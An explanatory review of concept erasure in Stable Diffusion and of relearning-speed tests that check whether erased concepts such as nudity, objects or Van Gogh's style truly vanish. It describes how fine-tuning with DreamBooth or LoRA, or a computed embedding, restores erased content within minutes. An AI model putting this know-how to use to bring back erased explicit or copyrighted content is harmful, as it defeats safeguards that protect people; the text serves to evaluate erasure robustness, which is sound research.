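# Relearning speed as a test of whether diffusion models have forgotten an erased concept

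## What is concept erasure, and why retrain a model to test it?

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model, which turns a written prompt into a picture, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style, a person's face or a class of object. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography and copyrighted paintings, so the models learn to draw those too. Erasure researchers have mostly worked with Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download its code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

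Developers tried two other remedies for explicit images before concept erasure. Stable Diffusion's first release included a filter that blocked them, but users could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 risky prompts through both versions. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. They proposed editing the weights of the finished model instead. This requires no retraining from scratch, and everyone who downloads the edited model gets the edit. They claimed that it removes a concept permanently and that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

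However, a user with access to the weights can also make the erased model relearn the missing concept. They fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) with images of the concept until it draws the concept again. How these models work determines whether the time this takes is evidence of what the erasure did.

### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to clean up noise. Stable Diffusion follows the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, its embedding. Between them sits the U-Net, the large network that does the drawing. One step of its training goes like this:

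1. The autoencoder compresses a training image into a latent $z_0$.
2. The training program picks a random timestep $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the noise in: $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so a late timestep means almost pure noise.
3. The U-Net receives the noisy latent, the timestep and the embedding $c$ of the image's caption, and outputs a guess at the noise.
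4. The program compares the guess with the true noise and adjusts the weights to shrink the error.

Over the whole training set, the quantity that training drives down is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the U-Net's weights and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$ for the noise it predicts. The double bars with the small 2s mean the squared distance between the predicted noise and the true noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images, captions, noise and timesteps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simplified form of the loss. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats until a clean latent remains.

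The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, every region of the half-finished picture produces a query vector, and every token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word), with embedding $c$, produces a key, $k = W_k c$, and a value, $v = W_v c$. The better a region's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added to the region. A name like "Van Gogh" therefore reaches the rest of the network through the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$.

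At drawing time there is one more trick, classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)],$$

with $s$ greater than 1, often 7.5. The bracket is, roughly, the model's own account of what the prompt adds to a picture.

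### Two ways to erase

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed, turns this bracket around. They keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and fine-tune a second copy so that its prediction for the concept matches

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing, t)].$$

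Because of the minus sign, the edited model learns to push a picture away from Van Gogh whenever it receives his name, whereas guidance would push it towards him. Training needs no paintings, because the copy being trained produces partly denoised latents from the concept's name and the frozen original supplies both predictions. It runs for 1,000 weight updates. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. For nudity, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

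The result also depends heavily on which weights the fine-tuning changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. It erased Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles mostly intact. ESD-u changes everything except cross-attention, and it also removed traces of his style from other artists' pictures. ESD's inventors recommend ESD-u for nudity, because a prompt can produce a nude without mentioning one. But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 5,000 images from prompts that paired a country's name with the word "body", and found nudity in 43% of ESD-u's images and 14% of ESD-x's. These prompts may have favoured ESD-x, which works through the text, because they all contained a word closely tied to nudity.

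UCE (Unified Concept Editing) involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrite only $W_k$ and $W_v$. For each concept $c_i$ in a set $E$ to erase, they choose a harmless destination $c_i^*$: the artist Kelly McKernan's name goes to "art", and "nudity" goes to the empty prompt. They also list a set $P$ of concepts to protect. Writing $W$ for either matrix, the new version is the one that minimises

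$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert_2^2.$$

The first sum makes the artist's name yield the keys and values that "art" used to yield. The second keeps the protected names where they were. Since this is a least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E} c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

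Computing it takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues could erase 100 artists at once with little damage to image quality, but quality fell sharply when they erased 500.

UCE leaves every weight outside the key and value matrices unchanged, including whatever weights render swirling brushwork. ESD-u changes many of those weights but can still miss most of a concept. In the method's original tests, erasing "church" mainly removed the crosses, and a classifier still recognised churches in 54% of the images, down from 74%.

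Three other methods are variations on ESD or UCE. SDD, from Kim and colleagues, trains the model's prediction for the concept to match its prediction for an empty prompt, using latents generated by a slowly updated copy of the model. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which repeats UCE's edit on newly computed embeddings that still produce the concept and takes about three seconds. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the text encoder against them with an ESD-style loss, using a set of unrelated prompts to protect image quality. Some newer generators, called flow-matching models, predict a velocity instead of noise, and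 *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for them.

### Teaching a model from a handful of images

Methods for adding a concept to a model came before methods for removing one. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) was designed to let people generate pictures of things no public model has been trained on, such as their own dog or backpack. The user supplies three to five photographs and captions them all "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that has almost no meaning to the model. Ordinary words such as "unique" work worse because training must first undo their existing meaning. Random strings such as "xxy5syt00" are no better, since the software may split them into single letters, which have associations of their own. An early version for Stable Diffusion used "sks", as *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. The word "dog" lets the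 model use what it has already learned about dogs, and training takes longer with the wrong class word or none.

In the notation above, the DreamBooth loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{inst}}, t)\rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, c_{\text{class}}, t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The left term, the instance loss, is the ordinary diffusion loss on the user's photographs, with the caption "a [V] dog". The right term, the prior-preservation loss, is the same loss on pictures the model generated from the prompt "a dog" before fine-tuning. The symbols $\epsilon'$ and $z'_t$ are the noise and the noisy latent for one of those pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Without this term, the model gradually forgets other dogs and starts to draw the user's dog whenever anyone asks for a dog. Ruiz and colleagues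 found that about 1,000 updates, or five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, were enough.

DreamBooth in its original form adjusts every layer of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to fine-tune, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models but which suits any layer that multiplies by a matrix. It freezes the existing matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

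$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Take a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000. Full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. LoRA with $r = 4$ adjusts 4,000 in $B$ and 4,000 in $A$, which is 8,000 in all, or 0.8% of the million. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the correction is zero too, and LoRA training on an erased model starts from precisely the behaviour that the erasure left.

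### Lost style or lost name?

Suppose someone asks an erased model for a Van Gogh and gets a bland landscape. The model may have lost the style itself, usually called removal, so that its weights can no longer produce those strokes and colours. Or it may have lost only the link from the name to the style, so that its weights can still produce them but the prompt no longer triggers them. This is usually called suppression, and the resulting landscape looks the same as it would after removal.

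Standard definitions of erasure do not separate them either. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the goal as a condition on output: given a prompt that includes the concept, the model must not return an image typical of it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, point out how little such a condition covers. It has the form

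$$p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}},$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ is the set of unwanted images and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ the limited set of prompts that the eraser thought to include. It constrains nothing outside that set, and nothing about a model whose weights differ slightly. (In practice the zero can only mean "too rare for a detector to find".)

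In at least one case, a model clearly kept the ability to draw a concept after it stopped responding to the concept's name. Gong and colleagues took a model from which UCE had erased nudity, so that the word "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated images. They computed an artificial embedding $c'$ for which the edited matrices gave nearly the same keys and values that the original matrices had given for "nudity". Given $c'$, the edited model drew nudes again without any retraining, because its U-Net could still draw them when it received the right signal. A successful search of this kind can expose suppression, but a failed one proves little, since the knowledge might remain in a part of the model that no input reaches.

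Retraining tests the weights directly. If erasure cut only the link between the style's name and the model's ability to produce it, fine-tuning just has to connect some word to that ability, which should take few updates and few reference images. If the style is really gone, training must build the palette, the brushwork and everything else from the same images. Retained knowledge should therefore shorten relearning, but this is a hypothesis about how training behaves and does not follow from the loss function. DreamBooth's rare token makes the test sharper because it gives the style a new name and so bypasses whatever the erasure did to the old one.

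Liu and Zhang propose that if a small change to the weights, together with some prompt, can bring a concept back, then the erasure never truly removed it. This criterion is hard to apply because a model can also learn a new concept through a small change. DreamBooth teaches models things they have never seen with a few photographs and about 1,000 updates. Training only a few parameters doesn't rule out new learning either, since Hu and colleagues found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on new language tasks while training a tiny fraction of the weights. An erased model that produces a passable Van Gogh after five minutes of retraining may therefore be recovering the style or learning it afresh. To distinguish the two, we need to measure how fast the model relearns the style and compare it with a never-trained model, one whose training data excluded the concept from the start.

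## How is relearning speed measured?

Researchers first timed relearning on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier's owner may have to make it forget a class, such as the face of someone who has asked for deletion. Training a new network without those pictures would work but takes too much computation to repeat for every request, so researchers edit the existing network instead, a process called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives the usual standard for success, that the edited network should be indistinguishable from one never trained on the data.

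Deleting a class's output from a network's last layer cuts its accuracy on that class to 0%, but everything the network learned about the class stays in the earlier layers. Low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network has forgotten the class. To test for this, researchers retrain the edited network on the forgotten pictures and count the epochs (full passes through those pictures) until its error falls to a set level. This count is the relearn time, and a short one suggests that the network still held information about the class.

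### The anamnesis index

A relearn time of six epochs means little by itself. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that its scale changes with the network and the dataset. They also saw edited networks regain much of their accuracy within a few steps and then fail for a long time to close the last gap, so the time to full recovery hid the fast start. Their anamnesis index (the word is Greek for recollection) addresses both problems:

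$$\text{AIN} = \frac{T_\alpha(\text{edited network})}{T_\alpha(\text{control})}.$$

$T_\alpha$ is the number of weight updates a network needs before its accuracy on the forgotten class comes within $\alpha$% of the original network's. Using a margin leaves out the slow final stretch of relearning. The index is the edited network's $T_\alpha$ divided by that of a control network trained from scratch without the class, which removes the scale of the counts. An index near 1 means that the edited network relearned the class no faster than the control, and an index far below 1 means that information remained. Chundawat and colleagues recommend a margin of 5 to 10%, because a wide margin pushes every ratio towards 1 and a very narrow one makes the result unstable. They used 5%, and *CovarNav* (2023), a later paper on unlearning, uses 10%.

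Two unlearning methods were compared on a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. One method trains a fresh network to imitate the old one, with a filter that blocks information about the forgotten class. The other keeps the old network and trains it on artificial noise images that raise its error on that class. Both methods appeared to work when judged by accuracy on the forgotten class, which fell to 0% with the filter and about 5% with the noise. The index, which divides a network's relearning time by the control's, was 0.81 for the filter but 0.11 for the noise, so the network trained on noise relearned the class in about a ninth of the control's time.

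The index was unreliable on two other network designs. In three tests of the filter method it was 143, 211 and 212, which Chundawat and colleagues attribute to a control that reached the target in a single epoch. It was also too low in one case, where a network that still recognised 99.37% of the handwritten digit it was supposed to have forgotten got a perfect 1. All twelve ratios in this set are whole numbers, so relearning time was probably counted in whole epochs. No network can then take less than one epoch, so if the control takes one, the ratio cannot fall below 1, however much the edited network remembers. Counting single updates avoids this.

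### Counting steps and images for a generator

An image generator has no accuracy, so the experimenter needs a concept score instead. The model draws pictures from a fixed list of prompts, an automatic tool checks each picture for the concept, and the score is the percentage in which the tool finds it. Write $S(\theta)$ for the score of a model with weights $\theta$. The recovery threshold is

$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,S(\theta_{\text{orig}}),$$

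where $\alpha$ is again the margin and has nothing to do with the $\alpha_t$ of the noise schedule. If the original model draws a recognisable Van Gogh in 90% of its pictures and the margin is 10%, the threshold is 81%.

Now fix the reference images and all the training settings, and let $\theta_k$ be the weights after $k$ updates. The number of relearning steps is the smallest number of updates at which the score reaches the threshold:

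$$K = \min\{k : S(\theta_k) \ge \tau\}.$$

The anamnesis index for a generator is then $K_{\text{erased}} / K_{\text{never}}$. In practice nobody scores a generator after every update, because each score takes hundreds of new pictures. If the experimenter scores the model every 50 updates and it first passes at update 200, it probably crossed the threshold between updates 150 and 200. Scores also fluctuate, so it is safer to require two passes in a row.

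The experiment can also run the other way. With the number of updates fixed at $k$, let $S_k(n)$ be the score after training on $n$ reference images. The matching count is

$$N = \min\{n : S_k(n) \ge \tau\}.$$

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports relearning as a number of images. After ESD-u had erased golf balls, the model relearned them from only 50 images. Keeping the number of training updates fixed matters in this kind of test, because more images otherwise tend to mean more training. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), for example, edited classifiers relearned from $N$ samples in a single epoch, so at a fixed batch size, doubling $N$ would also double the updates.

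Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, fixed both quantities, at 20 images and 50 updates, and compared how far the score moved:

$$\Delta = \frac{|p^{(50)} - p^{(0)}|}{|p_r^{(50)} - p_r^{(0)}|}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of generated pictures that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, the number in brackets counts updates, and $r$ marks the never-trained control. This ratio runs in the opposite direction to the anamnesis index, so a value above 1 means that the erased model recovered more than the control. Mandal and Gottwald applied the ratio to variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of image generator. The values lay between 0 and 0.32 for a handwritten digit and between 1.33 and 1.53 for men's faces, so the same methods seem to have left much more of the faces behind. The 0 came from a model whose pictures had become unrecognisable during unlearning, so it does not count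 as a success. Mandal and Gottwald also erased a class from a diffusion model but computed no ratio for it, because training the control from scratch would have taken too much computation.

Here is how the step ratio works out with invented numbers, for a budget of 1,000 updates:

| Erased model | Never-trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 400 steps | 0.125 |
| 380 steps | 400 steps | 0.95 |
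| not restored after 1,000 | 400 steps | above 2.5 |
| 50 steps | not restored after 1,000 | below 0.05 |
| not restored after 1,000 | not restored after 1,000 | none |

In the first row, the erased model needs an eighth of the control's training, which is strong evidence that something survived the erasure. In the second, it has almost no head start, and whether its ratio of 0.95 differs from 1 depends on how much the runs vary. If repeated runs of the control took anywhere from 350 to 450 steps, that ratio could be anything from 0.84 to 1.09. The first row's ratio of 0.125 would range only from 0.11 to 0.14.

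The control's results are easy to leave out, but they can change the conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) shows this with classifiers. It applies an attack from *Unlearning's Blind Spots* that uses a few examples of the missing class to set the network's output weights for that class. On one class, the attack raised accuracy from 0% to 83% in an edited network and from 0% to 86% in a control network retrained without that class, so the edited network's jump doesn't prove that it kept hidden knowledge. Across ten classes, the control reached between 39% and 86%. Its general ability to distinguish images was evidently enough to learn a new class from a few examples.

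### When the erased model is slower than the control

If the ratio is well above 1, something besides forgetting must be slowing the erased model down, because a model cannot retain less about a concept than one that was never trained on it. Chundawat and colleagues suggest that the edit may have moved the weights so far from their original values that the network can no longer return to them. They add that such a large change may itself reveal that something was removed.

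Results from language models suggest that general damage to a model can be mistaken for resistance to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers models made to unlearn hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Models treated with two methods that changed the target knowledge a great deal and other behaviour very little regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. However, damage does not always slow relearning. Chundawat and colleagues' noise method cut accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep from 84% to 20%, but the network still relearned the forgotten class nine times faster than the control.

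Erasure may also teach the model something that slows relearning. After ESD, the concept's name steers the model away from the concept. Relearning under that name must first undo this effect, which is absent in a model never trained on the concept. Some developers even train for slow relearning, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats it as a goal in itself.

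One way to separate these explanations is to teach both models something unrelated that neither has seen, such as a particular backpack. If the erased model is slow to learn that too, general damage is the likely cause. If it is slow only when the concept is taught under its old name, and not under a new one, the push is more likely. A routine check of image quality is a weaker substitute. Researchers usually run this check on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that most COCO concepts have little to do with the erased one. A model can therefore pass even if it has become worse at drawing closely related things.

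### When the threshold is never reached

If the step budget runs out before a model relearns the concept, the result is a lower bound, such as "more than 1,000 steps" rather than "1,000 steps". The ratio in the table above then becomes a bound too. If neither model relearns the concept within the budget, no ratio can be calculated, and the experiment needs a larger budget or different settings.

Averages need the same care. Suppose three runs of a model relearn the concept in 200, 300 and 400 steps, and two others still haven't after 1,000. Counting the two failures as 1,000 gives a mean of 580, which is too low by an unknown amount. Leaving them out gives 300, which is even further below the true mean. The median is 400 however many steps the failed runs would have needed, and the report should give it along with the success rate of three in five. Mandal and Gottwald had the same problem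 when they timed unlearning. One method didn't bring the share of men's faces down to their target within the allotted steps, and they put an asterisk beside its average time.

### Tools that recognise the concept

All these counts depend on a tool that detects whether a picture shows the concept, and different concepts need different tools. In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) tested one erasure method on objects, celebrities and explicit images, which calls for three tools.

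A nudity detector looks for exposed body parts and gives a confidence score for each. The experimenter chooses which parts count and the minimum confidence, so the same images can get quite different nudity scores. Such detectors can miss bodies in odd poses and can flag statues or skin-coloured cloth. A celebrity recogniser finds a face and matches it to a list of famous people, but it may return the closest match for a face that belongs to nobody. The experimenter must also decide how to count images with no detectable face. Excluding them would give a score of 100% to a model that generates two good portraits and 98 blurs.

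Style is harder to measure, since no single object marks a Van Gogh. A style classifier must choose from a fixed list of artists, so it may label any thickly painted landscape a Van Gogh. A style-similarity score avoids the list by using features from another network to compare the picture with the artist's own paintings. Those features also respond to subject matter, so a smooth photograph can score higher because it shows sunflowers. The comparison should exclude the reference images used in relearning, since the model could score well by copying them.

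CLIP similarity works for almost any concept. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, gives a high score when a picture and a text match, but unrelated pairs do not score zero. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a faithful Van Gogh scores 0.30 against the words "a painting by Van Gogh" and an unrelated picture scores 0.20. A threshold at 60% of the original model's score would be 0.18, which the unrelated picture already passes. To avoid this, recovery can be measured from the unrelated score upwards, as $(S - 0.20)/(0.30 - 0.20)$, where $S$ is the measured CLIP score, so that 0 means no trace of the style and 1 means full recovery.

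For tools that answer yes or no, most of a constant error cancels. If a detector flags a share $a$ of the pictures that show the concept and a share $b$ of those that do not, and the true share is $p$, then

$$S = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the detector flags a fraction $a = 0.8$ of the pictures that show the concept and $b = 0.02$ of those that don't. An original model that draws the concept in 90% of its pictures then scores 72%. A threshold at 90% of that score corresponds to a true share of about 81%, which is the intended 90% of the original model's share. The detector's errors no longer cancel if its error rates change during relearning. Pictures from the first few dozen updates may be malformed, and if the detector misses the concept more often in these, the model seems to relearn later than it did.

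Some classifiers are also too inaccurate to detect small changes. Mandal and Gottwald's was right about 98% of the time on digits and faces but only about 82% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They set their limits for successful unlearning to match these error rates, allowing the classifier to find the erased concept in 2% of generated images for digits and faces and 18% for ImageNet. A diffusion model could therefore count as having forgotten golden retrievers while the classifier still found them in nearly a fifth of its images, and a rise to 15% during relearning would be weak evidence that the concept had returned.

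### Settings that change the count

A toy calculation shows how much of the effect of the settings the control can remove. Suppose each update closes a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the distance between a model's weights and weights that draw the concept, and the score passes the threshold once the distance is down to $d^*$. A model that starts at distance $d$ then needs

$$K = \frac{\ln(d/d^*)}{-\ln(1-\rho)}$$

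updates. Dividing the erased model's count by the never-trained model's gives

$$\frac{K_{\text{erased}}}{K_{\text{never}}} = \frac{\ln(d_{\text{erased}}/d^*)}{\ln(d_{\text{never}}/d^*)}.$$

The fraction $\rho$ cancels out of the ratio, so a higher learning rate (the size of each update) makes $\rho$ larger and shortens both runs but leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio still depends on the threshold $d^*$. With $d_{\text{never}} = 1$ and $d_{\text{erased}} = 0.2$, it is 0.30 when $d^* = 0.1$ and 0.65 when $d^* = 0.01$, so the stricter threshold makes the same erasure look more thorough. The fraction cancels only if both models have the same $\rho$, which would not be the case if the erasure had damaged the model.

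The result of a relearning test can depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attacks on language models using different optimisers. With plain gradient descent, no model recovered any forgotten text, but the control, which had never learned the text, did not learn it either. With Adafactor, every model's general performance collapsed. With AdamW, the usual choice, models did recover text. An experimenter who tried only plain gradient descent would have concluded that every unlearning method was robust. A fair test therefore needs settings under which a model that has never learned the concept does learn it.

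Batch size is the number of pictures used in each update, so step counts from tests with different batch sizes aren't directly comparable. Chundawat and colleagues used a batch size of 256. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a test on Van Gogh's style with a batch size of 1, so 100 of its steps use fewer pictures than one of theirs. That test had 2,000 reference images made by the original model, but 100 updates could use at most 100 of them. A report should therefore give the number of pictures actually used as well as the number available.

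The choice of which layers to train during relearning can favour one erasure method over another. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that ESD-x is four times as robust as ESD-u. Its explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed and can reverse the erasure directly, whereas ESD-x changed only cross-attention. If that is right, a LoRA that trains only the attention layers could narrow the gap or reverse it. Full DreamBooth training and LoRA may then rank the methods differently, and both rankings could be correct.

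The training captions determine what the model has to relearn. If they include the artist's name, training can succeed by repairing only the link between the name and the artist's style. If they use a rare token instead, the scoring prompts must contain that token too. The other training data also matters. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, attacks that mixed the forgotten text with other text recovered the most from every unlearning method.

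Relearning scores depend partly on two random seeds. One sets the order of the pictures and the noise during training, and the other sets the starting noise for the test pictures. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) uses five seeds for all its evaluations. Mandal and Gottwald repeated their unlearning experiments ten times but ran each relearning test once, with 128 pictures per score. At that sample size, a model that draws the concept half the time will usually score between 41% and 59%. The small differences they found between methods on men's faces could easily be due to chance.

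### Why plot the whole curve

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* proposes an erasure method called CeFlune and tests how quickly erased models relearn Van Gogh's style. A detector found the style in 1% of the CeFlune model's pictures before relearning, 93.5% after 50 LoRA updates, and 100% after 100 updates. The final score alone would not show that the model had nearly finished relearning by the halfway point. Four other erased models, including those from ESD and UCE, reached between 81.5% and 98.5% after 100 updates. The model erased with AdvUnlearn rose from 8% to 27.5%, so for any threshold above that, its relearning time can only be reported as "more than 100 steps". All six models had been trained on Van Gogh, so the curves rank the erasure methods but give no anamnesis index.

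*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that extra relearning steps sometimes failed to improve the recovery of forgotten keywords from language models. The score at the end of a run may therefore be lower than an earlier peak.

The two models' curves can also cross, so which one looks faster depends on the threshold. For example, an erased model might climb to 60% within 50 updates and then stay there, while a never-trained model draws nothing recognisable until update 200 but reaches 90% by update 400. The erased model is several times faster at a threshold of 50%, but it never reaches 80%, so at that threshold the ratio has no upper limit. Chundawat and colleagues described this quick start and long stall in classifiers. Detecting it requires the full curves of both models.

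## How fast do erased objects and artist styles return?

Most erased models that researchers have retrained on an object or a painter's style recover at least part of it within minutes. How much returns depends on the object, the erasure method and probably which layers are retrained. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Liu and Zhang retrained models from which ESD or UCE had erased ten kinds of object and five painters. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, which introduces CeFlune, tracks the return of Van Gogh's style over 100 updates in six erased models. These studies compare erasure methods and measure how much of a concept returns within a fixed amount of training, but neither includes a never-trained model, so neither yields an anamnesis index.

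### Ten objects after 500 updates

Liu and Zhang took their ten objects from ImageNet and erased each one with ESD and with UCE. They then ran DreamBooth on the erased models for 500 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, weighting the prior-preservation and instance losses equally. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to classify pictures made before erasure, after erasure and after retraining. Each figure below is the percentage of pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to the right class. The figures come from the paper's first version (May 2025); a later version extends the comparison to six erasure methods.

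| Object | Original model | After ESD | ESD, then DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 54.25 | 0.00 | 98.50 |
| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 78.50 |
| English springer | 89.25 | 0.00 | 82.25 | 1.50 | 75.50 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 81.00 |
| Garbage truck | 78.75 | 0.00 | 41.00 | 11.00 | 88.00 |
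| Gas pump | 65.75 | 0.00 | 36.75 | 3.00 | 27.50 |
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 15.00 |
| Parachute | 93.00 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 0.85 | 80.00 |
| Tench (a fish) | 68.00 | 0.00 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 29.50 |
| Average | 74.88 | 0.48 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 58.25 |

ESD cut the average from 74.88% to 0.48%, and DreamBooth brought it back to 46.98%. UCE left 11.24%, which DreamBooth raised to 58.25%. Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress objects without removing them. They also observe that personalisation tools such as DreamBooth are a natural way to get round any erasure. But such tools can also teach a model things it has never seen, which weakens their conclusion.

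The averages also hide how much recovery varied between objects. If an object counts as restored once its accuracy reaches 90% of the original model's (a 10% margin), only the English springer is restored after 500 updates in the ESD models. In the UCE models, the cassette player, chain saw, church and garbage truck are restored. With a 20% margin, the count is two objects for ESD and seven for UCE. At either margin, the objects that fail have a relearning time of more than 500 updates, unless their accuracy peaked earlier and then fell.

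Such a result is weak evidence of forgetting, because the training could change the weights only slightly. Adam, the optimiser Liu and Zhang used, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update. After 500 updates at $10^{-6}$, few weights can have moved by much more than 0.0005. Liu and Zhang say they wanted a simple diagnostic and did not try to maximise recovery, so a longer run or a higher learning rate might well have restored more.

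### Why the objects differ

The English springer, French horn and parachute came back to at least 75% whichever method had erased them, while the gas pump, golf ball and tench stayed below 37% with both methods. The objects themselves or their reference images therefore seem to matter as much as the erasure does. The English springer returned to 82.25% after ESD even though the classifier has to tell it from many other dog breeds, so the tench's low score may not be due to the classifier giving no credit for a generic fish.

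The two erasure methods differed widely only on the chain saw, church and garbage truck, where accuracy after DreamBooth was about twice as high in the UCE models as in the ESD models. These three objects account for all of UCE's 11-point lead in average accuracy, and across the other seven, accuracy was slightly lower in the UCE models. UCE's edit is plausibly easier to bypass, since it changes only how the U-Net processes certain words and DreamBooth supplies a new word, but three objects out of ten are weak evidence for this.

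The strangest result is for golf balls. UCE had hardly erased them, since the model still drew a recognisable golf ball in 68.5% of its pictures, but after DreamBooth training on golf balls the figure fell to 15%. Relearning can't explain a drop, so either the training damaged the model or the two figures measure different things. They would measure different things if the prompts before retraining contained the words "golf ball" and the prompts afterwards contained DreamBooth's rare token. The 15% would then show that the model had barely learned the token, and it might still draw golf balls when asked for them by name. Liu and Zhang do not give their scoring prompts, so the table can't show which explanation is right.

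They do not state the number of reference images either, so readers cannot compare the results with a test based on image count, such as the one in which an ESD-u model relearned golf balls from 50 images. They describe retraining the text encoder along with the U-Net as optional, but do not say when they did it.

Chance in the scoring explains little of the spread. Almost every accuracy is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests that each was measured on 400 pictures. A score near 50% should then be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. UCE's 0.85% for the parachute cannot come from 400 pictures, so it may be an error. Liu and Zhang report only one accuracy per object, with no spread across repeated runs. Training with a different seed or another handful of photographs might have changed some of these accuracies considerably.

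### Four minutes for a cassette player

Liu and Zhang also timed the recovery of one object on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming computers. DreamBooth took about 245 seconds, averaged over three runs, so the attack needs little computation.

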